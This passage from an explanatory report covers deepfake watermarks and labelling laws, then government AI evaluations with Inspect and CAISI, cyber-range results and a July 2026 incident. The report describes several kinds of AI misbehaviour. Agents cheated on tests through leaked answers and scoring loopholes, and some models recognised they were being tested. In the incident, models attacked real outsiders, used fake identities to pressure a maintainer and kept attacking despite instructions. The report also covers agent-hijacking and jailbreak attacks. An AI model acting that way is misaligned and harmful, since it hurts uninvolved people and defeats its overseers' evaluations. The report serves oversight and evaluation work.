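| Cropped, and compression removes 80% of the signal | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |

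The watermark survives the cropping alone, but not cropping and compression together. If the software reports a watermark only when the ratio is at least 5, random variation will cause a false alarm for about one in 3.5 million unmarked images. A detector with a specificity of 92% wrongly flags about one in 12 genuine images.

Real watermarks are more sophisticated but have similar limits. Google DeepMind's SynthID marks images, video and audio. 박 reported that Google had applied it to more than 180 billion images and videos by October 2026. In tests, cropping and compressing a file in a particular way could remove the mark.

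The other way is a signed record of a file's origin. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that developed it. A camera, generator or editing program records what it did, computes a short code from the file's contents, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the file without signing a new record, the code no longer matches. But the record is part of the file's metadata, so an editing program can drop it, and a screenshot doesn't contain it. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the events in a video happened as its caption claims.

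If software finds neither a watermark nor a signed record, the file may be a genuine photograph, a fake whose mark someone removed, or a fake that never had one.

Watermarks can also make detectors worse. In the voice detector experiment described earlier, watermarking only the synthetic training voices raised the equal error rate from 16% to 75%, far worse than guessing. If labelling laws succeed, much of the synthetic speech available for training will carry a watermark. The researchers' solution is to train detectors on watermarked voices, both genuine and synthetic.

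### Fakes that carry no mark

Park Hyun-woo, head of AI at the Korean security company RaonSecure, told ZDNet Korea that attackers can remove a watermark or use an openly available model to make deepfakes that never had one. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home controls the software around it and can often switch off the step that adds the watermark. A foreign company without staff or assets in South Korea may ignore the labelling duty because the authorities have few ways to punish it.

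Detection reaches these makers, which is the best argument for it. Marking makes the output of cooperative companies easy to recognise, but it doesn't stop the detector from raising false alarms. In the earlier example of an office that screens 10,000 clips with a 92% accurate detector, suppose 80 of the 100 fakes carry a watermark that survives. Software finds those 80 with almost no false alarms. The detector then catches 18 of the other 20 fakes but still flags 792 genuine clips, so only 2% of the clips it flags are fake.

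Signatures on genuine recordings would reduce the false alarms. If half of the genuine clips had a valid signature from the camera, the detector could skip them and would flag only 396. A representative of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told ZDNet Korea that such cameras are already on sale. But most existing phones and cameras presumably don't sign what they record, and those that do can still film a fake on a screen and sign the footage.

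The representative also proposed that the chips that run AI models sign the output, so that investigators could legally trace a fake to the service that made it. Such a signature might be harder to switch off than a software watermark. But the proposal would require chipmakers around the world to cooperate, and it would not cover chips already in use.

### Labelling rules in the EU and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of generative AI to give its output a machine-readable mark, and people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. A YouTuber who earns a living from AI videos could therefore have a labelling duty in the EU but has none under South Korea's AI Basic Act. The EU rules were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment gave generators already on the market a short extension for the machine-readable mark.

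China combines labelling with detection. Its labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require AI services to add visible labels and a hidden mark in the metadata. Platforms must check uploaded files for that mark. If a file has no mark but the platform finds other traces of AI, it must tell viewers that the file is suspected to be AI-generated. Detection thus catches some AI-generated files that lack the mark. But a platform that relied on an inaccurate detector would put this warning on many genuine videos.

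Neither labels nor detectors address the main harm of sexual deepfakes, because a fake nude image can humiliate the person shown even if every viewer knows it is fake. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has therefore banned AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, under an amendment described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The ban can force an app off the market, but it will be hard to enforce against someone who runs an open-weight model privately.

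### Do companies comply?

Little evidence exists so far on how many companies comply with labelling rules. The EU's duties are only months old. In South Korea, the grace period for most fines under the AI Basic Act lasts until at least January 2027, so a company that left out its labels during the June 2026 elections was unlikely to be fined. The fines in North Gyeongsang went to people who used deepfakes in a campaign, not to the companies whose software made them.

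The Future of Life Institute's representative told ZDNet Korea that even a company that complies has no good way to prove it. The company's own tests would show that it adds a mark, but not how often the mark survives after users edit and share the file.

A government could use its own tools to measure fairly cheaply how often labels and watermarks survive sharing. Officials could generate a few hundred images and videos with each popular service, send them through KakaoTalk, YouTube and Instagram, and count how many still had a readable mark. For visible labels, they would need only an ordinary customer account. For hidden watermarks, they would also need the developer's checking software. Google made its software available worldwide in October 2026, but governments might have to legally require other companies to provide theirs.

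## How do national AI institutes test models with their own software?

National AI institutes' evaluations test the model itself, unlike detectors and labels. The British institute, AISI, runs many of its own evaluations with Inspect, software it released in May 2024. The UK government described Inspect at the time as the first AI safety testing platform led by a state-backed body to be released for wider use.

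### One evaluation from start to finish

In a hypothetical Inspect evaluation, an institute tests how well a model can break into small web servers. Its staff write 20 tasks, each with a server that has a security flaw and a secret code that an intruder can read only by exploiting the flaw.

The manual for UK AISI's *Inspect* software divides an evaluation into three main components: a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a table with one row per task. One column holds the instructions to the model and another holds the target, in this case the secret code.

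The solver is the procedure that gets an answer from the model. The simplest one sends a prompt and collects the reply. For hacking tasks, the institute would use an agent, a program that runs the model in a loop. In each round, the model outputs a command, receives the result and uses it to generate the next step.

These commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that contains the target server and the model's tools. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect stays outside the sandbox. When the model requests a command, Inspect sends it into the sandbox and returns the output. The model can therefore damage only what is inside the sandbox, as long as the isolation holds.

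The scorer compares the code that the model submits with the target. Testers can't do this with open-ended answers, such as an explanation of how to repair the flaw, so they often have another AI model grade them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that testers then check a sample of the AI model's grades against human ones. The network has ten members, including Britain, the United States and the EU.

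A model can respond differently to the same prompt each time, so the institute runs every task five times. These are the invented results:

| Number of tasks | Successes per task, out of five | Total successes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 30 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **20** | | **48 of 100** |

By default, Inspect averages the scores for the attempts at each task and then averages across tasks, as UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* describes. In this case, the resulting pass rate is 48%.

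If the 100 attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 38% to 58%. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, and the institute has tested only 20 tasks. To see how well the model would do on similar tasks, it should divide the standard deviation of the 20 task averages (0.447) by the square root of 20. This gives a standard error of 10 percentage points and an interval twice as wide, from 28% to 68%.

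Repeating the same tasks would barely narrow the interval, which would run from about 29% to 67% even with unlimited attempts. To halve its width, the institute would need about 80 tasks, and people with hacking expertise would have to write and check the other 60.

The pass rate also depends on what counts as success. The model solved 60% of the tasks at least once, but only 30% every time. The first number matters more for an attacker who can keep trying, and the second for a company that wants a reliable assistant. The US centre, CAISI, showed the effect of repeated attempts using attacks that trick an AI agent into obeying an outsider. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

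Suppose instead that the model tried each of the 20 tasks once and failed them all. The usual formula would give a standard error of zero, as if the model were certain never to succeed. The Wilson interval, a common method for such cases, gives a range from 0% to 16%. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* recommends an interval that works for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%.

Finally, Inspect logs the prompts, commands, answers and scores. Suppose a colleague reads the log and finds that, in one of the six tasks the model always solved, someone had left a file containing the secret code in the sandbox. The institute deletes the file and runs the task again. The model now fails all five attempts, and its pass rate falls to 43%. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* describes a similar mistake in a real CAISI evaluation, where agents found an answer in a configuration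 file.

Others can repeat the test only if the institute also records the exact versions of the model and the code, the company that served the model, and all the settings.

### The infrastructure around Inspect

A researcher could probably run this example on a laptop. Running hundreds of evaluations on several models, some of them secret or dangerous, takes much more infrastructure. In June 2026 AISI published a guide to its own. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* divides the infrastructure into five layers:

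- Evaluate is the testing framework, Inspect. It makes results repeatable and allows testers to compare models from different companies.
- Isolate covers the sandboxes, which should match the risk of the test. The sandboxing toolkit offers ordinary containers for simple tests and virtual machines, which provide stronger separation, for high-risk ones.
- Connect sits between the researchers and the companies whose models they use. It lets the institute audit these calls and control their cost. If each attempt in the example used a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at $5 per million, the test would cost $500 per model. Fifty such tests on ten models would cost $250,000.
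- Run provides the researcher's computer, data and computing power, and a way to turn a finished experiment into an application that others can use.
- Scale provides enough computing power to host the largest open-weight models.

The layers determine which questions an institute can answer. An institute needs strong isolation to safely test whether a model would break out of a sandbox, a kind of test AISI increasingly runs. If it lacks the computing power to host a large model, it depends on a company to run the model, even if anyone can download it.

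AISI suggests that other organisations could use the Playbook to build "their own AISI". This is somewhat optimistic, because AISI has published the code for only parts of its system, and a government that copies it would still need engineers and access to a supercomputer. But the engineers wouldn't have to repeat the two years AISI spent working out the design.

### Who uses Inspect?

Inspect has spread well beyond the British government. In 2024 AISI, the Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact launched Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made evaluations. According to Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals*, researchers could run its dozens of tests with a single command, including some that had previously taken a long time to set up. By June 2026 the collection had more than 200 tests. The number of people who had contributed code to Inspect itself rose from over 50 to over 240 in the same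 period.

Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own framework. Another evaluator, METR, built its cloud testing platform on Inspect. AISI says other government institutions use Inspect and the sandboxing toolkit. It names few of them, but it helped CAISI adopt the sandboxes.

These figures come from AISI and measure how popular the software is, not how good the tests are. The decisions by METR and Apollo are better evidence, since testing models is their business and switching software takes a lot of work. But if many evaluators use the same software, they also share its faults. In late 2026, developers fixed a bug that shifted the answer letters when a multiple-choice question had blank options, according to UK AISI's release notes. A fault like this could make a scorer mark correct answers as wrong for everyone who used it.

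### What other institutes wrote and borrowed

The table compares the three governments whose software is easiest to compare.

| Institute or country | Wrote | Borrowed | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Inspect, sandboxing toolkit, Playbook | Public benchmarks, code from outside contributors | Testing advanced models |
| US CAISI | Private and public benchmarks, log-reviewing tool, statistical methods | Inspect's agent and sandboxes, AgentDojo, other groups' benchmarks | Testing advanced models |
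| Singapore | Project Moonshot, a testing guide for applications | Public benchmarks | Apparently, helping companies test their products |

CAISI was renamed in the second half of 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the main government contact for companies that want their models tested. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it test their models before release, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

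CAISI has concentrated on writing tests and borrowed much of the software that runs them. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports that CAISI used Inspect's built-in agent for tasks that required tools. CAISI had developed two of the benchmarks, PortBench, in which the model must rewrite a program in another programming language, and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges from a platform developed at Arizona State University. Another benchmark came from OpenAI, whose models were in the comparison.

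Institutes can save a great deal of work by borrowing existing tools. CAISI based its hijacking tests on AgentDojo, a framework by researchers at ETH Zurich. In several days, CAISI's staff fixed bugs, connected AgentDojo to Inspect and added new tasks, such as tricking the agent into sending out all of a user's files. They then published the improved version. Companies also write tests for CAISI. In October 2026, Scale AI published a benchmark for judging the risks of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

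CAISI also developed a way to combine results from different benchmarks into one score. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

Software finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model scoring 200 points higher should solve it 75% of the time, and one scoring 400 points higher should solve it 90% of the time.

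This score is convenient for comparing dozens of models, but it relies on the assumption that a more able model is better at everything. CAISI gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so a model exceptional only at hacking could get an ordinary overall score. An official worried about cyberattacks should look at the hacking results separately.

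Besides testing models, CAISI advises other evaluators. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented draft voluntary practices for companies and independent testers in January 2026. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* announced a further report on statistical methods. In November, CAISI asked for comments on a draft about uplift, the extent to which AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Uplift is closer to what governments worry about than benchmark scores are, but measuring it requires experiments with people.

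Like Inspect, Singapore's Moonshot comes with many public benchmarks, queries models and logs the results, according to the International Network. For advice on testing applications, its guide refers readers to a starter kit from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. A company testing hiring software, for example, has to decide whether it is worse to miss strong candidates or to let weak ones through. That depends on the company's aims, so a general test of the underlying model can't settle it.

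South Korea, Japan and the EU belong to the same network, whose guide gives only Inspect and Moonshot as examples of evaluation software. Other members may have written their own, but evaluators who follow the guide are likely to start with British or Singaporean software. For the EU, the guide instead cites the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires evaluations to produce results that others can reproduce and that hold outside the test. This approach gives companies less support than Moonshot does and places more requirements on them.

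The network's guide mainly covers existing automated tests. It excludes tests of safeguards and uplift, and refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. The institutes' common guidance is therefore least complete for some of the tests that matter most for dangerous abilities. AISI and CAISI work more closely with each other and have tested at least one model together, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows.

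### Weak prompting

A model can fail a test because the testers gave it unclear instructions, poor tools or too little time. Testers therefore try different prompts and settings, a process called capability elicitation. But if they tune these on the same tasks they use for the final score, the score will be too high.

The International Network recommends that testers use separate tasks for each stage: two to five to explore the model's behaviour, 70–80% of the tasks to tune the prompts, and 20–30% for the final score. The guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they work badly for small evaluations. In the invented example, they would leave only four to six of the 20 tasks for the final score. With five tasks that varied as much as the original 20, the confidence interval would be nearly 80 percentage points wide.

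UK AISI has published its own elicitation protocol. It says Inspect can run agents made by AI companies, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI. Running these agents helps because a model may do better with tools its developer designed for it.

CAISI has to balance getting the best performance from each model against comparing models fairly. In the DeepSeek evaluation, it used the settings the developer recommended but kept the agent and token budget the same for all models. It notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, agents and budgets.

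Weak attacks can also make a model look safer than it is, since testers can prove that an attack works but can't rule out that someone will find a better one. When CAISI and AISI tested an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best existing hijacking attack succeeded 11% of the time. The two institutes then designed attacks specifically for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used during development.

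### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. It might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise follow, or do worse on a dangerous task. The result would be a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

A sandbox can contain clues that a model is being tested. UK AISI asked an agent to explore its own environment, with most outside network access blocked, and the agent identified the institute by name from details left in the system. Because the institute evaluates models, identifying it gives a model good reason to suspect a test.

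Testers can remove such clues and make tasks more realistic. They can also search the logs for places where the model mentions a test, and the network's guide recommends reporting these alongside the score. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the guide describes measuring this as an open research problem.

### Leaked answers and loopholes

AI companies train models on large amounts of text from the internet, which may include a public benchmark and its answers. A model trained on the answers can get a high score without being able to solve similar new problems.

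An agent can also find answers during the test. CAISI built a tool that uses a language model to search its logs for cheating, and staff checked the cases it flagged as successful cheating. Some agents had looked up published solutions online, and others exploited loopholes in the scoring, for example by producing the required effect on a server without using the intended security flaw. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were much more common, and the tool may have missed some cases.

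Testers can block internet access where a task doesn't need it, but this doesn't stop a model from using answers it learned in training, so they also need questions that developers haven't seen. CAISI keeps PortBench private and adds private tasks to a public hacking benchmark. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, started a separate testing programme in July 2026 that withholds its data from developers. The programme begins with image-processing models in quantum science, genomics and public safety video, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

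A lower score on a private test doesn't prove that answers to a public one leaked. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 5 percentage points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 16 on the private PortBench. Public tasks in its training data could explain the difference, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini trailed Opus by similar amounts, 6 and 19 points. PortBench may be harder and so separate strong models better.

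Outsiders also can't check private questions for errors or bias. CAISI partly addresses this by choosing its benchmarks before it sees the results, so it can't pick those on which a model does badly. It could also let another institute inspect the questions, though each additional reader increases the risk of a leak.

### Testing from the outside

Institutes usually have to test a company's model through an interface that accepts a prompt and returns an answer. They can't see the internal calculations behind the answer or retrain the model to check whether it is refusing to use an ability it has. Researchers could do both if they had the model's parameters, although they still can't reliably read a model's intentions from its calculations.

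The interface may not provide the model at its full capability, because companies that serve the same model may use different settings or a compressed version that saves computing power. The network's guide therefore advises testers to record who served the model and whether its safeguards were on, and to investigate if their first results differ substantially from published ones.

Institutes can avoid some of these problems with open-weight models by running the models themselves. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud computers and first reproduced one of the developer's published scores to check its setup. The Scale layer of AISI's Playbook is for running the largest models. With closed models, an institute can do only what the developer's agreement or the law allows.

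Even with full access, an evaluation gives only what UK AISI calls a "snapshot" of a system. The developer may change the model or its safeguards a week later. A tester can easily repeat the test in Inspect by changing only the model's name in the command, but somebody has to tell the institute about the new version.

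## What have state evaluations found, and what changed because of them?

State evaluations have found striking capabilities in AI models, but outsiders can trace few changes to the evaluations. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models could take over a well-defended simulated company network without human help. Britain's cyber security agency issued new advice the same day, but OpenAI had already given the models its highest risk rating for hacking. The clearest changes followed a test that went wrong in July 2026, when a model attacked a real software project.

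### Breaking into a hardened network

The December result comes from Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network used to test hacking ability. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing and building it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a weak path for models to find in earlier ranges, but it did not leave one in Zero Energy.

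Each model started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login for it. AISI told it only that it had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research division. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

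| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives a Wilson interval of 76% to 100% for its true success rate on this network. Repeated runs on one network are much weaker evidence about other networks.

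Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a real company with good defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the models were tested with their cyber safeguards off, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with them. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responded to alarms. A real security team might well notice an attack that lasts 15 hours. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates.

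The models also had better starting access than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let them pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The test doesn't show that they could have got in from outside, although they still had to find their own way through the rest of the network. AISI could find out whether they can by correcting the router's settings and repeating the test. Based on the median run, 12 more runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000, which is very little compared with five months of building.

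Other limits may have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI noted that better agent software, a larger budget or a human steering the model could improve the results. It is also unclear how the result applies to most companies, because they rely on cloud services and Zero Energy had none.

### Progress since April

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the simulation. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports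 that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on an industrial control network that no model had beaten before.

We can't infer a rate of progress from these results, because the ranges differ in too many ways. The best evidence that Zero Energy is much harder than The Last Ones is that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, though according to The Decoder, Sol nearly completed The Last Ones in AISI's tests. The router mistake probably doesn't explain the gap between Sol and the two Astra models, since Sol presumably had the same advantage.

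AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Two models now solve it every time, so AISI can use it to compare them only on speed and cost. To keep measuring the strongest models, the institute probably has to start building each new range before any model has beaten the current one.

### What followed the cyber results

The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the day AISI published. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to reassess their risk, expose less of their systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. This response is a documented effect of a state evaluation on a government, but it's too early to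 know whether organisations have followed the advice.

There is less evidence of an effect on OpenAI. Under the company's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing the second ability. But in August 2026, based on its own preliminary tests, OpenAI had already announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch in November, two weeks before AISI published. AISI said its results supported the rating.

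AISI could have influenced OpenAI's rating privately. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before the model's release, so OpenAI may have known the results when it settled the rating. The company had also been strengthening the model's safeguards. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in the company's own tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. No public evidence connects this improvement to AISI's work.

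In April, AISI's evaluation similarly came after the developer had decided how to release its model. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported that Anthropic had already decided to withhold Mythos Preview from the public and offer it to selected technology companies so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. The evaluation was still useful because Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful, and AISI independently confirmed that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models. AISI also urged organisations to improve their basic security.

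### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

The American centre, CAISI, has published comparisons of Chinese and American models. In September 2025 it tested three models from DeepSeek and four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST announced that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions from an outsider. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American models with 8%. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as evidence of American dominance in AI.

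The finding about agents is useful to any company that might build an agent on DeepSeek, and a twelvefold difference is too large to be explained by quirks in the prompts. The jailbreak result matters less than it seems to because DeepSeek's models are open-weight. A determined criminal can retrain them to stop refusing, so better refusals would mainly have hindered casual misuse.

The objections to the framing are stronger. A test that counts only Chinese official narratives can't show whether American models have a political slant. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports and so benefits when a foreign competitor does badly. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a good reason for an institute in another country to repeat them.

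In 2026 CAISI and Britain's AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. AISI reported that the model trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. AISI is not entirely neutral either, since it depends on American companies for early access to their models.

A government that knew only that Chinese models "trail" American ones might underestimate them. In 2026, AISI's comparison of open and closed models found that the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder reports that a cyber range test of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are prices per attempt, so they don't show which model is cheapest per successful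 attack.

If a gap of four to seven months persisted, an open-weight model able to solve Zero Energy could appear in the first half of 2027. Its developer couldn't stop users from removing its safeguards. But UK AISI warned that its comparison doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

CAISI's evaluations have had no obvious effect on policy or on the Chinese developers. Australia and Taiwan had already banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, months before the first evaluation. DeepSeek can use the findings to improve later models, but it can't fix copies people have already downloaded. The evaluations are most likely to affect companies choosing a model, but nobody seems to have measured whether any of them changed their choice.

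### Testing safeguards

The best evidence that state testing leads to fixes comes from tests of safeguards, because developers have confirmed some of the fixes. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have combined the flaws with another weakness to take control of the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed the two flaws within one business day.

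AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI said that the institute sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Depending on the weakness, the company changed the product, enforced its policies differently, or retrained the filters that screen requests and answers. OpenAI's account is fairly credible because giving it meant admitting that its safeguards had weaknesses. But the company didn't publish how much harder the safeguards were to defeat afterwards, which would be the best measure of what the testing achieved.

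Systems remained vulnerable after these repairs: in February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, against the best-defended systems. Fixing individual weaknesses is still worthwhile because it can make an attack slower and more expensive, but a developer can't treat a round of state testing as proof that its safeguards will hold.

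In October 2026, AISI assessed a different safeguard, which is to remove dangerous biological data before training open-weight models that work with proteins. AISI found this filtering effective and selective, which presumably means that it limits dangerous abilities while leaving useful ones largely intact. It also found that the protection may not survive further training, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do. No government or developer appears to have announced a change in response, but only six weeks have passed, and a developer could easily start filtering its data without mentioning AISI.

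### Why influence is hard to measure

The most successful state evaluations may leave no public trace. If AISI finds a serious flaw in an unreleased model and the developer fixes it before launch, the public sees only a model without the flaw. It would see the same thing if the developer had found the flaw first, or if AISI had never tested the model and the flaw had never existed.

Secrecy is often justified, since publishing a flaw before the developer fixes it would help attackers. But it also means that most claims about the evaluations' influence come from people with an interest in making them. The UK government (2025) said that AISI was "already helping companies identify and fix vulnerabilities" before their systems came into wide use, but it funds the institute and wants to show that the money is well spent. Developers can use cooperation with a state institute to show that they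 take safety seriously.

The published cases are also a selective sample. By December 2025, UK AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems but published separate evaluations of only some of them. The unpublished evaluations may include its most important findings, or tests that found nothing and led to no changes.

An institute could make its influence easier to judge without revealing how to exploit a flaw. It could record when it reported each flaw, how serious it was, whether the developer already knew about it, and whether a retest still found it after the fix. Six months later, it could publish the totals. The idea would not be new to AISI or the NCSC, which explored in 2025 how far cyber security's disclosure practices could work for AI safeguards.

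### The July 2026 incident

The most serious known failure of a state evaluation happened at AISI. In July 2026, the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. It gave the models access to the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it disabled the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

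Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the intended victim uses. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages and reusable accounts online, which later agents found and used.

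AISI found no evidence that the incident caused real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". The activity began on July 25. The institute's security team noticed it only on July 28, when a general alarm flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour, but nobody had been monitoring the agents closely enough to stop them earlier.

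Some of the causes were AISI's own mistakes. In a number of runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible within the permitted limits, but agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the network at all, but found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions.

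AISI described the incident as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover in a controlled evaluation. The finding was valuable, but the evaluation was not controlled in the most important way, because the maintainer had never agreed to take part and the maintainer, not AISI, kept the malicious code out of the project.

### What the investigations found

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on October 23. In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation with no internet access. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. As they added more evidence, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm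 a real person. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 pieces included.

When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The instruction helped a great deal, and AISI should have given one in July, but testers can't rely on instructions alone to contain a model.

The team built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether other models behaved similarly. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test.

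| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The figures for some models are hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might attack less often if it took the targets to be real. The newer Anthropic models have low rates, but they also recognised much more often that they were being tested on their conduct. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in the first explanation,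 but AISI's data can't rule it out.

AISI and Anthropic agree on the main facts. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic judged its model to have shown severe overreach and dishonesty. AISI shared the transcripts with METR for independent review. That review is important because AISI was investigating a failure of its own test, and Anthropic a failure of its own model.

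### What AISI and others changed

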